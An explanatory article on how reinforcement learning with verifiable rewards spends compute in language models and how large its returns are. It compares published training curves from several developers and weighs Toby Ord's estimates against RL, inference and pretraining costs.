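# Returns to additional reinforcement-learning compute and rollouts in language models

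## How reinforcement learning spends compute, and what "returns" means

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of mostly human-written text. Since late 2024, developers have put more and more computation into a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL). The model attempts problems whose results a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or code with a test suite, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) made the method famous. The returns to RL are the capability gained from each further multiple of this computation.

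If those returns are small, AI progress may follow a human-data-capped trajectory, in which capability stays limited by what pretraining on human data supplies. If they are large, it may follow an experience-scaling trajectory, in which capability keeps rising with the amount of the model's own trial and error. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give some support to each in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They argue that a model trained to reproduce human examples is limited by them, which is a reason to prefer trial and error. But they also conclude that pretrained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute unlock it. This leaves open how far RL can take a model beyond what it gained in pretraining.

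### One training step

A rollout is one complete attempt by the model at one problem, including its reasoning. Many current recipes score rollouts by comparing them with one another. This idea comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The usual method before GRPO needed a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt would go. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average result of a group of attempts.

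Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question of how RL scales (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). One step of their basic setup goes like this:

1. The training program draws 48 problems from a pool of about 53,000 mathematics questions.
2. The current model writes 16 rollouts for each problem, 768 in all. Each can run to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 of written solution.
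3. A checker strips out the reasoning and compares the final answer with the known one. A correct rollout earns a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1.
4. For each problem, the program subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is that rollout's advantage.
5. An update to the model's weights makes the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more probable, and the tokens of the others less probable. The updated model then goes on to new problems.

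If 4 of a problem's 16 rollouts succeed, and a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the group's average reward is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages of the four successes add up to about +6.9, and those of the twelve failures to about −6.9. Rewards of +1 and −1 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in scale. On a harder problem with one success in 16, that success would get +3.87 and each failure −0.26, so a rare success has a much larger effect than a routine one. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

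The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the effect as making the model "more like the answers marked as correct and less like the others." But the marking is coarse. In GRPO, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). If a rollout runs into two dead ends before it reaches the right answer, training reinforces the dead ends too. Pretraining involves no such judgement of quality. It gives every token of the text equal weight, and the model learns to predict each one.

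### Where the compute goes

RL compute is the compute used to generate rollouts and to update the model on them. Unlike pretraining, which uses existing text, RL requires the model to generate its own training data, and to keep generating more because each update changes the model.

In most measurements, generating rollouts takes longer than updating the model on them. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time of a training step, with the highest figure from tasks with long outputs. In their own runs, generation took 49% of the time, and 58% on a variant with longer reasoning.

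Rollout length accounts for much of that spread. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a report on reasoning models for Cantonese, gives figures from both ends of the range. In the less compute-intensive first stage, training took 41% of the time for the larger of its two models, and generation took only 23%. In the second stage, which used longer reasoning, generation took 87% of a typical step. Rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and took most of the clock time. Checking the answers took only about 11 seconds over the 150 steps of the first stage, although test suites and simulated environments can take much longer. Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 processors for generation and 16 for training, and ran the two at the same time, which means some rollouts come from a slightly out-of-date version of the model.

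These are all shares of time or hardware, and shares of arithmetic would look different. A model generates tokens one after another and has to fetch its weights from memory repeatedly. Memory bandwidth is therefore the main limit on generation speed, as *SortedRL* (2026) explains, and much of the processor's capacity for arithmetic goes unused. Training, by contrast, can process all the tokens of a finished rollout together. By the usual rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. So generation can account for most of the GPU-hours but less than half of the arithmetic. This matters when comparing studies, because a tenfold increase in GPU-hours need not be a tenfold increase in operations or rollouts.

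### Ways to spend more

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the budget for generating rollouts as a product:

rollouts = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × update steps

Training on 48 problems per step, with 16 rollouts for each, produces 768,000 rollouts in 1,000 steps. Khatri and colleagues report that the first 1,000 or so steps of most of their runs took about 1,500 GPU-hours, which works out to about seven GPU-seconds per rollout, including training.

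A developer can raise any of the three factors. More steps usually mean repeating problems, since a thousand steps of 48 problems each is already close to a full pass through a pool of 53,000. More rollouts per problem give a steadier group average and a better chance of at least one success on a hard problem. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that generation time was roughly proportional to the number of rollouts. "More problems" can mean a larger batch at each step, which is the factor in the product, or a larger pool of distinct problems, which gives the model something new to practise on but does not by itself add rollouts.

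Longer rollouts and larger models also use more compute, but the product leaves them out because they change the compute per rollout. Cheng and colleagues still count rollouts, arguing that nobody can reliably estimate beforehand how many tokens a model will write during training. The maximum number of tokens per question can differ greatly between runs. The *DeepSeekMath* run sampled 64 outputs per question with a limit of 1,024 tokens each, for a maximum of about 66,000 tokens per question. Khatri and colleagues sampled only 16 outputs per question, but their longer limit allowed about 229,000 tokens.

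### Pass@1, pass@k and inference compute

Returns can be measured with pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, or pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts. Evaluators usually make the pass@1 estimate less noisy by averaging over several attempts. Khatri and colleagues, for example, hold out 1,000 problems from the training pool for validation and have the model try each one 16 times every 100 training steps. The labels are not always reliable. Cheng and colleagues at one point write "pass@16" for an average over 16 attempts, which is an estimate of pass@1.

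Two models can have the same pass@1 and very different pass@16. Suppose one model always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem one time in four. Both have a pass@1 of 25%. Given 16 independent attempts at each problem, the first still solves 25% of them, while the second solves 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or about 99%. RL that made the second model solve every problem reliably would raise its pass@1 from 25% to nearly 100%, but its pass@16 by only about one percentage point. Researchers disagree about whether such a change counts as new capability.

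Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses to answer, and it grows with the length and number of the model's attempts. Increasing it can raise scores without further training. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 that went straight from pretraining to RL, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% pass@1 during RL on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one raised the same model's score to 86.7%. The model's responses also grew steadily longer during training, so it used more inference compute per attempt at the end than at the start. Part of the apparent return to RL therefore requires extra inference compute each time a user asks a question.

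### Three shapes of curve

Researchers mostly describe returns with one of three curves. The first is a power law, the usual curve in pretraining, where the usual measure is loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token. In the simplest power law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same fraction. The second curve is log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy. This is a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale. The third is sigmoidal, or S-shaped on that scale. It rises slowly at first, then faster, and then flattens towards a ceiling. The numbers below are illustrative.

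| Curve | 1× compute | 10× | 100× | 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law in loss (lower is better) | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.28 | 1.02 |
| Log-linear in accuracy | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Sigmoidal in accuracy, ceiling at 60% | 20% | 35% | 48% | 55% |

The two accuracy curves are at most two points apart up to 100×. Khatri and colleagues trained the same recipe three times and put a margin of error at least that large on their fitted ceilings. The curves may therefore be indistinguishable on a chart that covers only a 100× increase. The gap grows to ten points by 1,000× and would be more than twenty by 10,000×.

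The word "diminishing" causes confusion here because log-linear returns already diminish steeply per unit of compute. On the log-linear row, the first 15 points take 9 extra units of compute, the next 15 take 90, and the 15 after that take 900. People who disagree about whether RL has diminishing returns are disagreeing about how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds, and whether that number holds or shrinks with further increases.

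The slope matters so much because tenfold increases in RL compute soon become large relative to pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute of DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. One tenfold increase would raise that to 37.5%, and a second would raise it to 3.75 times the pretraining compute.

Measured returns also depend on where in training the measurement starts. In Khatri and colleagues' runs, the score rose quickly during roughly the first pass through the problems and more slowly after that, and they excluded the early period from their fits. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* likewise found that early training supplied a disproportionate share of the final gain, in a much smaller model. A slope that includes this early rise overstates the gain a developer can expect from adding compute to a run that is already long.

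Some flattening comes from measuring performance as accuracy. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and the log-linear row in the table would reach that limit at around 200,000×, so no trend of that kind can continue indefinitely. Percentage points also understate progress near the top. A nine-point gain from 50% to 59% removes 18% of a model's errors, while the same gain from 90% to 99% removes 90%.

This upper limit is one reason why Khatri and colleagues preferred a sigmoid to a power law when they fitted accuracy. They fitted both curves to the first half of their longest run. The power law predicted an eventual score of 100%, or 74% if they left out more of the early data, while the sigmoid predicted 64.5% in both cases. The run levelled off near 65%. The sigmoid clearly did better, but it has a ceiling built in, and a good fit over one run is weaker evidence about what happens with far more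 compute. Because 65% is far below 100%, the upper limit on accuracy does not explain why this model stopped improving there.

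## The curves that developers have published

The run that levelled off near 65% was a research experiment on one fixed model. Companies that sell models have mostly published charts in which scores keep rising. OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Cursor and Microsoft have each done so since 2024, and several describe the rise as log-linear. But the companies chose what to show, and most left out details needed to calculate the return on each tenfold increase in compute.

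### OpenAI's o1 and o3

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, plots the model's pass@1 on AIME against RL compute in one panel and inference compute in another. Both compute axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI removed their numbers. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that each panel covers almost exactly a hundredfold increase in compute. By his reading, that increase in RL compute raised o1's score from about 33% to about 66%, or about 16 percentage points per tenfold increase. On a 15-question AIME paper, the full gain amounts to about five more correct answers.

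The panel starts partway through training. OpenAI reports a pass@1 of 12% for GPT-4o, its earlier general-purpose model. If o1 was built from GPT-4o, as the analysis firm SemiAnalysis believes, it had already gained about 20 percentage points before the first point on the chart. OpenAI reports 74% for the finished o1, but it ran that test with the maximum inference compute.

OpenAI showed a longer curve in the launch video for o3 in April 2025. Ord reads it as a rise from about 26% to 88% on another version of AIME over four orders of magnitude of compute. Training of o1 accounts for the first three orders of magnitude and training of o3 for the fourth. The average gain is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the slope of the first chart. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because only the last tenfold increase comes from a model that is not in the first chart.

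The presenters did not explain the compute axis. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, concludes that it most likely measures RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% on AIME with about one ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If that figure included pretraining, the model would probably have had too little training to score so well.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement from o1 to o3 came from compute. SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, which would rule out better pretraining as the cause. But OpenAI could still have improved its reinforcement-learning method or the problems it trained the models on, which would make the return to compute look larger than it was.

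Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains why the slope could also be too low for later models. RL was a small part of OpenAI's training costs at the time of o1 and o3, so the company had little need to use that compute efficiently. Better algorithms and more varied training tasks have probably made the curve steeper since then. However, Epoch AI does not estimate a new slope and considers the o1 and o3 data too limited for strong conclusions in either direction.

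AIME cannot show whether gains continue at 15.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, because one more tenfold increase from 88% would take the score past 100%. As of October 2025, Ord knew of no RL training curve from OpenAI on any other benchmark.

### Grok 4

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) moved the claim to a harder test and a much larger budget. The company says that it ran RL on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the compute used previously, and that performance rose smoothly throughout. Its chart plots pass@1 on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. The compute axis again has no numbers.

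Accounts of the launch differ on what "ten times" compares. Palazzolo writes in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. R&D World reports that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, instead claimed ten times more than any rival model. xAI can measure its own compute use but could only have estimated that of its rivals.

Several other things changed along with compute. xAI expanded its training tasks from mainly mathematics and code to many more domains, and it says that new infrastructure and algorithms made training six times more compute-efficient. If that sixfold gain came on top of ten times more compute, Grok 4 had the equivalent of 60 times more, or almost 1.8 orders of magnitude. Attributing the whole improvement to a tenfold increase would then overstate the slope by nearly 80%. The chart also has separate labels for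 results without tools, with tools and with extra test-time (inference) compute, so its highest scores are not due to RL alone.

### Muse Spark

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its Superintelligence Labs. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) plots the model's performance during RL on the training problems and on a held-out set of tasks. On the training problems, both pass@1 and pass@16 grow log-linearly with the number of RL steps. Accuracy on the held-out tasks also rises as training continues. Meta concludes that RL made the model more reliable without reducing the diversity of its reasoning, and that the gains "predictably generalize" to tasks it had not seen.

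The pass@16 result bears on the dispute over whether RL adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, because RL that only improved reliability would barely raise pass@16. But the result is for problems that the model trained on, and a model can learn the answers to those without getting better at others. The held-out tasks are a check on this, but Meta describes only accuracy for them, not pass@16. It also uses "log-linear" only for the training problems. For the held-out tasks, it says that the model "smoothly improves", which would also be true if the curve were slowly flattening.

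Meta measures RL compute in steps, which works only if every step takes about the same amount of compute, but steps take more as rollouts get longer. If the average rollout length grows with the square root of the number of steps, total compute grows with the number of steps to the power of 1.5, so ten times as many steps take about 32 times as much compute. A model that gained 15 points per tenfold increase in steps would then gain only 10 per tenfold increase in compute.

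For Muse Spark the error could go either way, because Meta penalised long reasoning during training. On AIME and some other evaluations, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then began to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again. The compute used per step presumably followed the same pattern. Outsiders cannot correct the error because, as *Life After Llama* points out, Meta did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training data.

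### Coding agents

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, published the first detailed curves for agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps to reach a goal. These tasks are closer to paid work than mathematics problems with short answers, which are an easy case for RL, and they take longer to attempt.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a coding model trained with 20 times more RL than its predecessor, Composer 1. Both use the same pretrained model, which makes this a cleaner comparison than o1 with o3 or Grok 3 with Grok 4. Cursor reports that scores on its internal benchmark of real coding problems quickly passed those of Composer 1 and kept rising, with the largest gains on difficult tasks. It calls the improvements predictable but does not publish a fitted curve or a forecast made before the run to support this.

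For Composer 2, Cursor trained an open model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, further on code and then applied RL. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) plots both the average score and the best result from several attempts, and both rise during RL. This supports Meta's finding and avoids its main weakness, since memorised answers are unlikely to explain the rise. Cursor measured both scores on held-out tasks and never trained on the same problem twice.

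Some of the tasks came from CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' coding sessions. A typical CursorBench solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, so the result applies to substantial work. But Cursor designed its training environments to resemble real use of its editor as closely as possible, so the curve measures returns on tasks much like those the model was trained on.

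Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) has the most informative curves, because Microsoft shows how it constructed them. The paper reports log-linear gains over thousands of training steps on AIME 2025, a hard subset of LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), and SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software projects. Training began with a model that had never seen examples of step-by-step reasoning, so the curves show its reasoning training from the start.

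A second chart shows the history of the mathematics and programming run. Training collapsed several times because small numerical differences between the software that generated rollouts and the software that trained on them built up over many steps. Going back to an earlier checkpoint often failed because the damage had begun long before the scores dropped. Microsoft therefore collected about a million successful rollouts from the run, trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model to imitate them, and resumed RL from there. It used the same method to move the run to newer and better pretrained models as they became available. It also raised the maximum rollout length in stages, from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000.

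The long climb therefore combines successive runs that started from different pretrained models. This affects the slope, because a better pretrained model can by itself raise the results of RL. Cursor tested this by giving three copies of a smaller model different amounts of further pretraining, then an identical RL run. The copies that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps. Some of Microsoft's gain may likewise come from pretraining compute, which its RL curve does not count.

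Microsoft's sampling method is another reason not to use training steps as a measure of compute. The program first generates 16 rollouts for each problem. If none succeeds, or if more than 12 do, it abandons the problem; otherwise it continues to 128. The abandoned rollouts use compute but never contribute to a training step. As the model improves, more problems from a given pool become too easy, so the program may have to discard more of them to fill each batch.

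The scores on the SWE-bench Verified curve may also partly reflect recall of pretraining data. Cursor notes that OpenAI stopped reporting results on this benchmark after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the correct fixes from memory.

### Missing runs and missing benchmarks

Microsoft is unusual in showing its failed runs. If a company starts several runs and publishes only the one that improved most, its curve will overstate the gains to expect from another company's run or from its own next one. Nobody outside the companies can tell how large this effect is.

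Published curves also exclude the experiments that come before a successful run. Epoch AI compared spending at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs took a minority of research and development compute at all three. Including the experiments would change the slope of a curve if longer runs needed disproportionately more preparation, and Microsoft's repeated collapses suggest that they might. If experiments always used three times as much compute as the final run, ten times more compute for the run would still mean ten times more in total, and the slope would stay the same.

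The choice of benchmarks also favours RL. Nearly all of these curves come from mathematics, programming and questions with definite answers, where a program can check the result. Chetan Rane of Scale AI, who runs training environments for AI companies, is more cautious about other work. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that there is evidence of some generalisation but that "there are fundamental limitations." His company earns money by building environments for specific tasks, so it benefits if generalisation is limited.

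### RL's share of training compute

Few developers have disclosed how much they spend on RL. These are the main figures, from the smallest share to the largest.

| Model | RL compute | Relative to pretraining | Source of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10²⁰ operations | under 0.01% | estimate by Epoch AI |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 140,000 H100 GPU-hours | under 1% | estimate by Epoch AI |
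| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 H800 GPU-hours | 3.75% | Khatri and colleagues |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 10 times Grok 3 | roughly equal | Ord, from a chart in the launch video |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | 20 times Composer 1 | more than 100%, counting all post-training | Cursor |

The two smallest figures are weak evidence of what advancing the frontier requires. Before RL, both models were trained on written reasoning that came partly from other companies' reasoning models, so they gained some of the benefits of RL that those companies had already done.

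The DeepSeek figure is the best documented, and it is a ratio of GPU-hours. Epoch AI's breakdown of R1's training put the pretraining of the base model at about 2.66 million hours on the same type of chip, and the 100,000 hours of RL are 3.76% of that. The ratio of arithmetic operations was probably smaller. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that RL uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak capacity and pretraining 15% to 35%. At the midpoints of those ranges, RL would have used about 1.9% as many operations as pretraining.

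Outside estimates can be far off. Before DeepSeek published its costs, Epoch AI had put the RL stage of R1 at about 20% of pretraining. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* later reported that DeepSeek had disclosed a cost of $294,000, about 5% of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. DeepSeek is one of the more open developers, so estimates for closed companies need even wider margins of error.

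OpenAI has given only a ratio, a tenfold increase from o1 to o3. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that RL spending was still small at every company, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for "huge gains". He expected it to reach hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. By October 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to using as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Cursor's statement of February 2026 is the newest direct disclosure cited here, and Cursor specialises in one kind of task. A general-purpose developer with a much larger pretraining run could use more compute for RL than Cursor does, and RL could still be a smaller share of its total.

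RL's share of the training cost determines how much the next tenfold increase in RL adds to the total. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, ten times more RL would have added about a third to the combined cost of pretraining and RL. If RL already cost as much as pretraining, the same increase would multiply the combined cost by 5.5. Tenfold increases would also take longer. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, and Epoch AI argued soon afterwards that such jumps would end once RL caught up with the largest training runs. RL compute could then grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch AI estimated was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes around 20 months. Even if each one still added 15 points, scores would rise about five times more slowly than they did between o1 and o3.

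## What RL compute buys compared with longer thinking and pretraining

The gain of 15 or 16 percentage points per tenfold increase in RL compute should be compared with what the same compute could achieve by pretraining a larger model on more text or letting the finished model think for longer. In October 2025, Ord compared the three options on a common scale and concluded that RL is by far the least efficient. He estimated that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain that a hundredfold increase in pretraining used to bring. His estimate combines a few measurements with several assumptions, and critics have challenged most of the steps.

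### RL against inference compute

On OpenAI's o1 chart, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raises the AIME score from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. The RL panel shows 16.5 points per tenfold increase, which Ord treats as half the inference slope. At half the slope, RL compute needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. A tenfold increase in RL compute then raises the score as much as about a threefold increase in inference compute (the square root of ten), and matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute takes a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute (100²).

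The figure of 10,000 is a little high even on his own readings. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, a 60-point climb takes about 4,300 times as much RL compute. At 15.5 points, the slope of the longer o3 curve, it takes about 7,400 times as much.

Ord finds nearly the same inference slope as o1's for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME, and a similar one for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. He adds that some models level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

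His checks on the RL slope are weaker. He observes that o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, as his rule predicts for a tenfold difference in RL compute. But any other improvement in o3 would also reduce the tokens it needs. He finds the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. This would fit his rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3, but he has no independent figure for GPT-5's RL compute.

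Epoch AI considers these data too limited for strong conclusions, but it agreed in February 2026 that extra inference is often the cheaper option for tasks a model can already solve. Inference may be even cheaper than Ord estimates, because he mostly leaves out methods such as generating many answers and picking the best. Epoch AI disagrees with Ord about the RL slope, which depends on the training algorithm. It points to an experiment, at much lower compute than o1 or o3, in which one recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Because the ratio of the slopes is an exponent, if RL's slope doubled, matching 100 times more inference would take 100 times more RL instead of 10,000.

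A different objection, from the online discussion of Ord's essay, is that RL and inference are not interchangeable. Suppose Grok 4 received 10,000 times as much RL as an early version that was little more than a pretrained model. Ord's rule implies that the early version should match the finished one if it gets 100 times more inference compute. Few people would expect that, because a model that has not learned to check its work and recover from mistakes may gain little from writing 100 times as much. On this view, RL raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping.

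Epoch AI partly agrees, saying that RL has made some tasks possible that no amount of inference compute could achieve before. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, likewise sees some reason to believe that new models reach scores that were almost impossible for earlier ones, however much was spent. However, METR compares whole models, which also differ in pretraining. Despite this objection, Ord's rule can still be used to compare two reasoning models whose scores are both still rising with inference compute, but it undervalues RL when applied to a model with almost no RL.

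### From inference to pretraining

Ord compares RL with pretraining using estimates by Jones (2021) and Epoch AI that 1,000 times more inference compute gives about the same capability as 100 times more training compute. By his rule, achieving the same gain through RL takes 1,000², or 1,000,000, times more RL compute. Pretraining compute grew roughly a hundredfold from each GPT model to the next between GPT-1 and GPT-4, so by this calculation, one more jump of that size would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

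| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 100x more inference raises o1 from about 20% to 80% | Read from a chart |
| 100x more RL raises o1 from about 33% to 66% | Read from a chart |
| The RL slope holds over 10,000x | Read from the o3 chart, on one type of test |
| 1,000x more inference matches 100x more pretraining | Estimated from other systems |
| That rate also applies to reasoning models | Assumed |
| The RL slope holds over 1,000,000x | Assumed |

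Without rounding, the calculation gives 280,000 to 640,000 instead of a million. This rounding error is small compared with the uncertainty in the calculation's assumptions. Jones's estimate came from programs that play the board game Hex, and language models may trade training for thinking at a different rate. The calculation also assumes that 1,000 times more inference would be useful, but the o1 chart covers only a hundredfold increase.

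Ord finds the poor result plausible because RL gives a model far less information to learn from per unit of compute than pretraining does. But this disadvantage would explain a shallow slope only if it grew during training. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute for the same result, its curve would sit further to the right but be just as steep.

If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of training steps n, total compute grows as n², so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If each tenfold increase in steps adds a fixed number of points, each tenfold increase in compute adds half as many.

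DeepSeek-R1-Zero came close to this pattern. Its average response length grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. With a constant number of rollouts per step, the first 8,000 steps would have used about 51 times as many tokens as the first 800. The slope against tokens would then be about 1.7 times lower than the slope against steps, which is most of the factor of two Ord found between RL and inference. A developer could avoid this loss by limiting rollout length, but the model might then not learn to use long answers.

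Repeating training problems could also flatten the curve, because the model learns less and less from them that carries over to a benchmark. While RL was cheap, adding compute was easier than writing new problems. As RL becomes expensive, developers have more reason to expand both together, and the slope may improve. For these reasons, one participant in the discussion guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 tenfold increases in compute for each tenfold increase in pretraining, compared with Ord's figure of 3. This is also a guess, but it changes the practical outlook considerably. The last column of the table below uses Epoch AI's estimate that total training compute grows about fourfold a year, and assumes that RL compute grows at the same rate.

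| Tenfold increases in RL per tenfold increase in pretraining | RL needed to match 100x more pretraining | Time at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (Ord) | 1,000,000x | 10 years |
| 2 | 10,000x | 6.6 years |
| 1.5 | 1,000x | 5 years |
| 1 (no disadvantage) | 100x | 3.3 years |

### What the next tenfold increase costs

Ord thinks RL was worthwhile at first, despite the poor slope, because it started from a small base. The next table shows how a tenfold increase in RL compute affects total training cost, with pretraining set at 1.

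| RL compute before the increase | Total cost before | Total cost after | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 10% of pretraining | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 |
| Equal to pretraining | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5 |
| 10 times pretraining | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2 |

If returns are log-linear, every row represents the same gain in points. Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. OpenAI used 9% more training compute and got a gain that would otherwise have required about three times as many tokens per answer.

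He estimates that by October 2025 RL compute had grown about a millionfold, while total training cost had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase, he writes, would multiply that cost by a million. If RL and pretraining start out equal, the multiple is closer to half a million, which is just as unattainable. For Grok 4, he calculates that xAI would have to replace each of its 200,000 GPUs with five data centres the size of the one that housed them all.

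Even so, RL can remain cheaper than longer answers after its cost has caught up with that of pretraining. If RL and pretraining each cost one unit, increasing RL tenfold adds a one-time cost of nine units, while tripling the length of every answer adds twice the original cost of serving the model. RL is therefore cheaper if serving the model over its lifetime, with answers at their original length, would cost more than 4.5 units, or 2.25 times the original training cost. Ord says that leading developers already spend more on deployment than on training, but he doesn't say how much more.

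A developer with a growing budget would also put only part of the increase into RL. Suppose that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds p points, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds r points, and the gains add up. The best split gives RL a share of r/(p + r). At Ord's rates, p is three times r, so RL should get a quarter of the compute. If the developer keeps that split, each tenfold increase in the total budget adds p + r points, a third more than pretraining alone would add.

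So even Ord's pessimistic estimate is compatible with scaling RL further, though it implies that xAI, which reportedly spent about equally on RL and pretraining for Grok 4, spent too much on RL. Alternatively, RL may have a better slope than Ord thinks, or may teach skills that pretraining cannot. The simple sum also leaves out any effect of better pretraining on what RL can achieve.

### Gains that users pay for

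The calculations so far treat RL and longer answers as alternatives, but reasoning models use both. Ord tried to separate their effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, from earlier in October 2025. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, then extended the trend back to the length of the older model's answers. The gap between the two models' scores at that length is the gain from RL at equal inference compute. The rest of the improvement comes from longer outputs.

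| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer outputs | Share from longer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the reasoning model's outputs were up to 30 times as long as the older model's. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI had earlier tested the reasoning model with its thinking turned off and attributed about half of the benefit to RL. Ord points out that the model still wrote about twice as much as the older one in that test, so the half attributed to RL includes some gain from length. If Sonnet 3.7 had a better starting point than he assumed, RL's own contribution would be even smaller. The 92% figure results partly from fitting a straight line to scores near zero, but he says longer outputs still account for most of the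 benefit with any S-shaped curve.

The results describe one pair of models from early 2025, and they are better evidence of who pays for the improvement than of what caused it. The developer pays for RL once, while longer answers add a cost every time the model runs. But Ord says the older model could not have made good use of answers 30 times as long. The 28 points on MATH therefore needed both RL and length. Splitting those points equally between the two, and adding the other 6 to RL's share, would credit RL with 20 of the 34 points, or 59%.

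Inference costs can also rise because models are completing larger tasks, which would cost more to give to a person too. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from models using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. Only the second makes AI less competitive with human labour. If a task takes a person ten times as long and costs ten times as much to run on a model, the model keeps its cost advantage.

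Epoch AI argues that the burden on users is temporary because the price of a given capability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that prices generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, falling prices cancel a threefold increase in the cost of an answer in about six to eight months.

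The price decline may not last, and benchmarks may overstate it. Epoch AI expects that models below some size will never be strong general agents. It also notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere. Customers who want the newest capability still have to pay the high initial price. But developers train some of the cheaper models on a frontier model's reasoning, so part of the price decline comes from earlier RL.

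### Thinking for longer than in training

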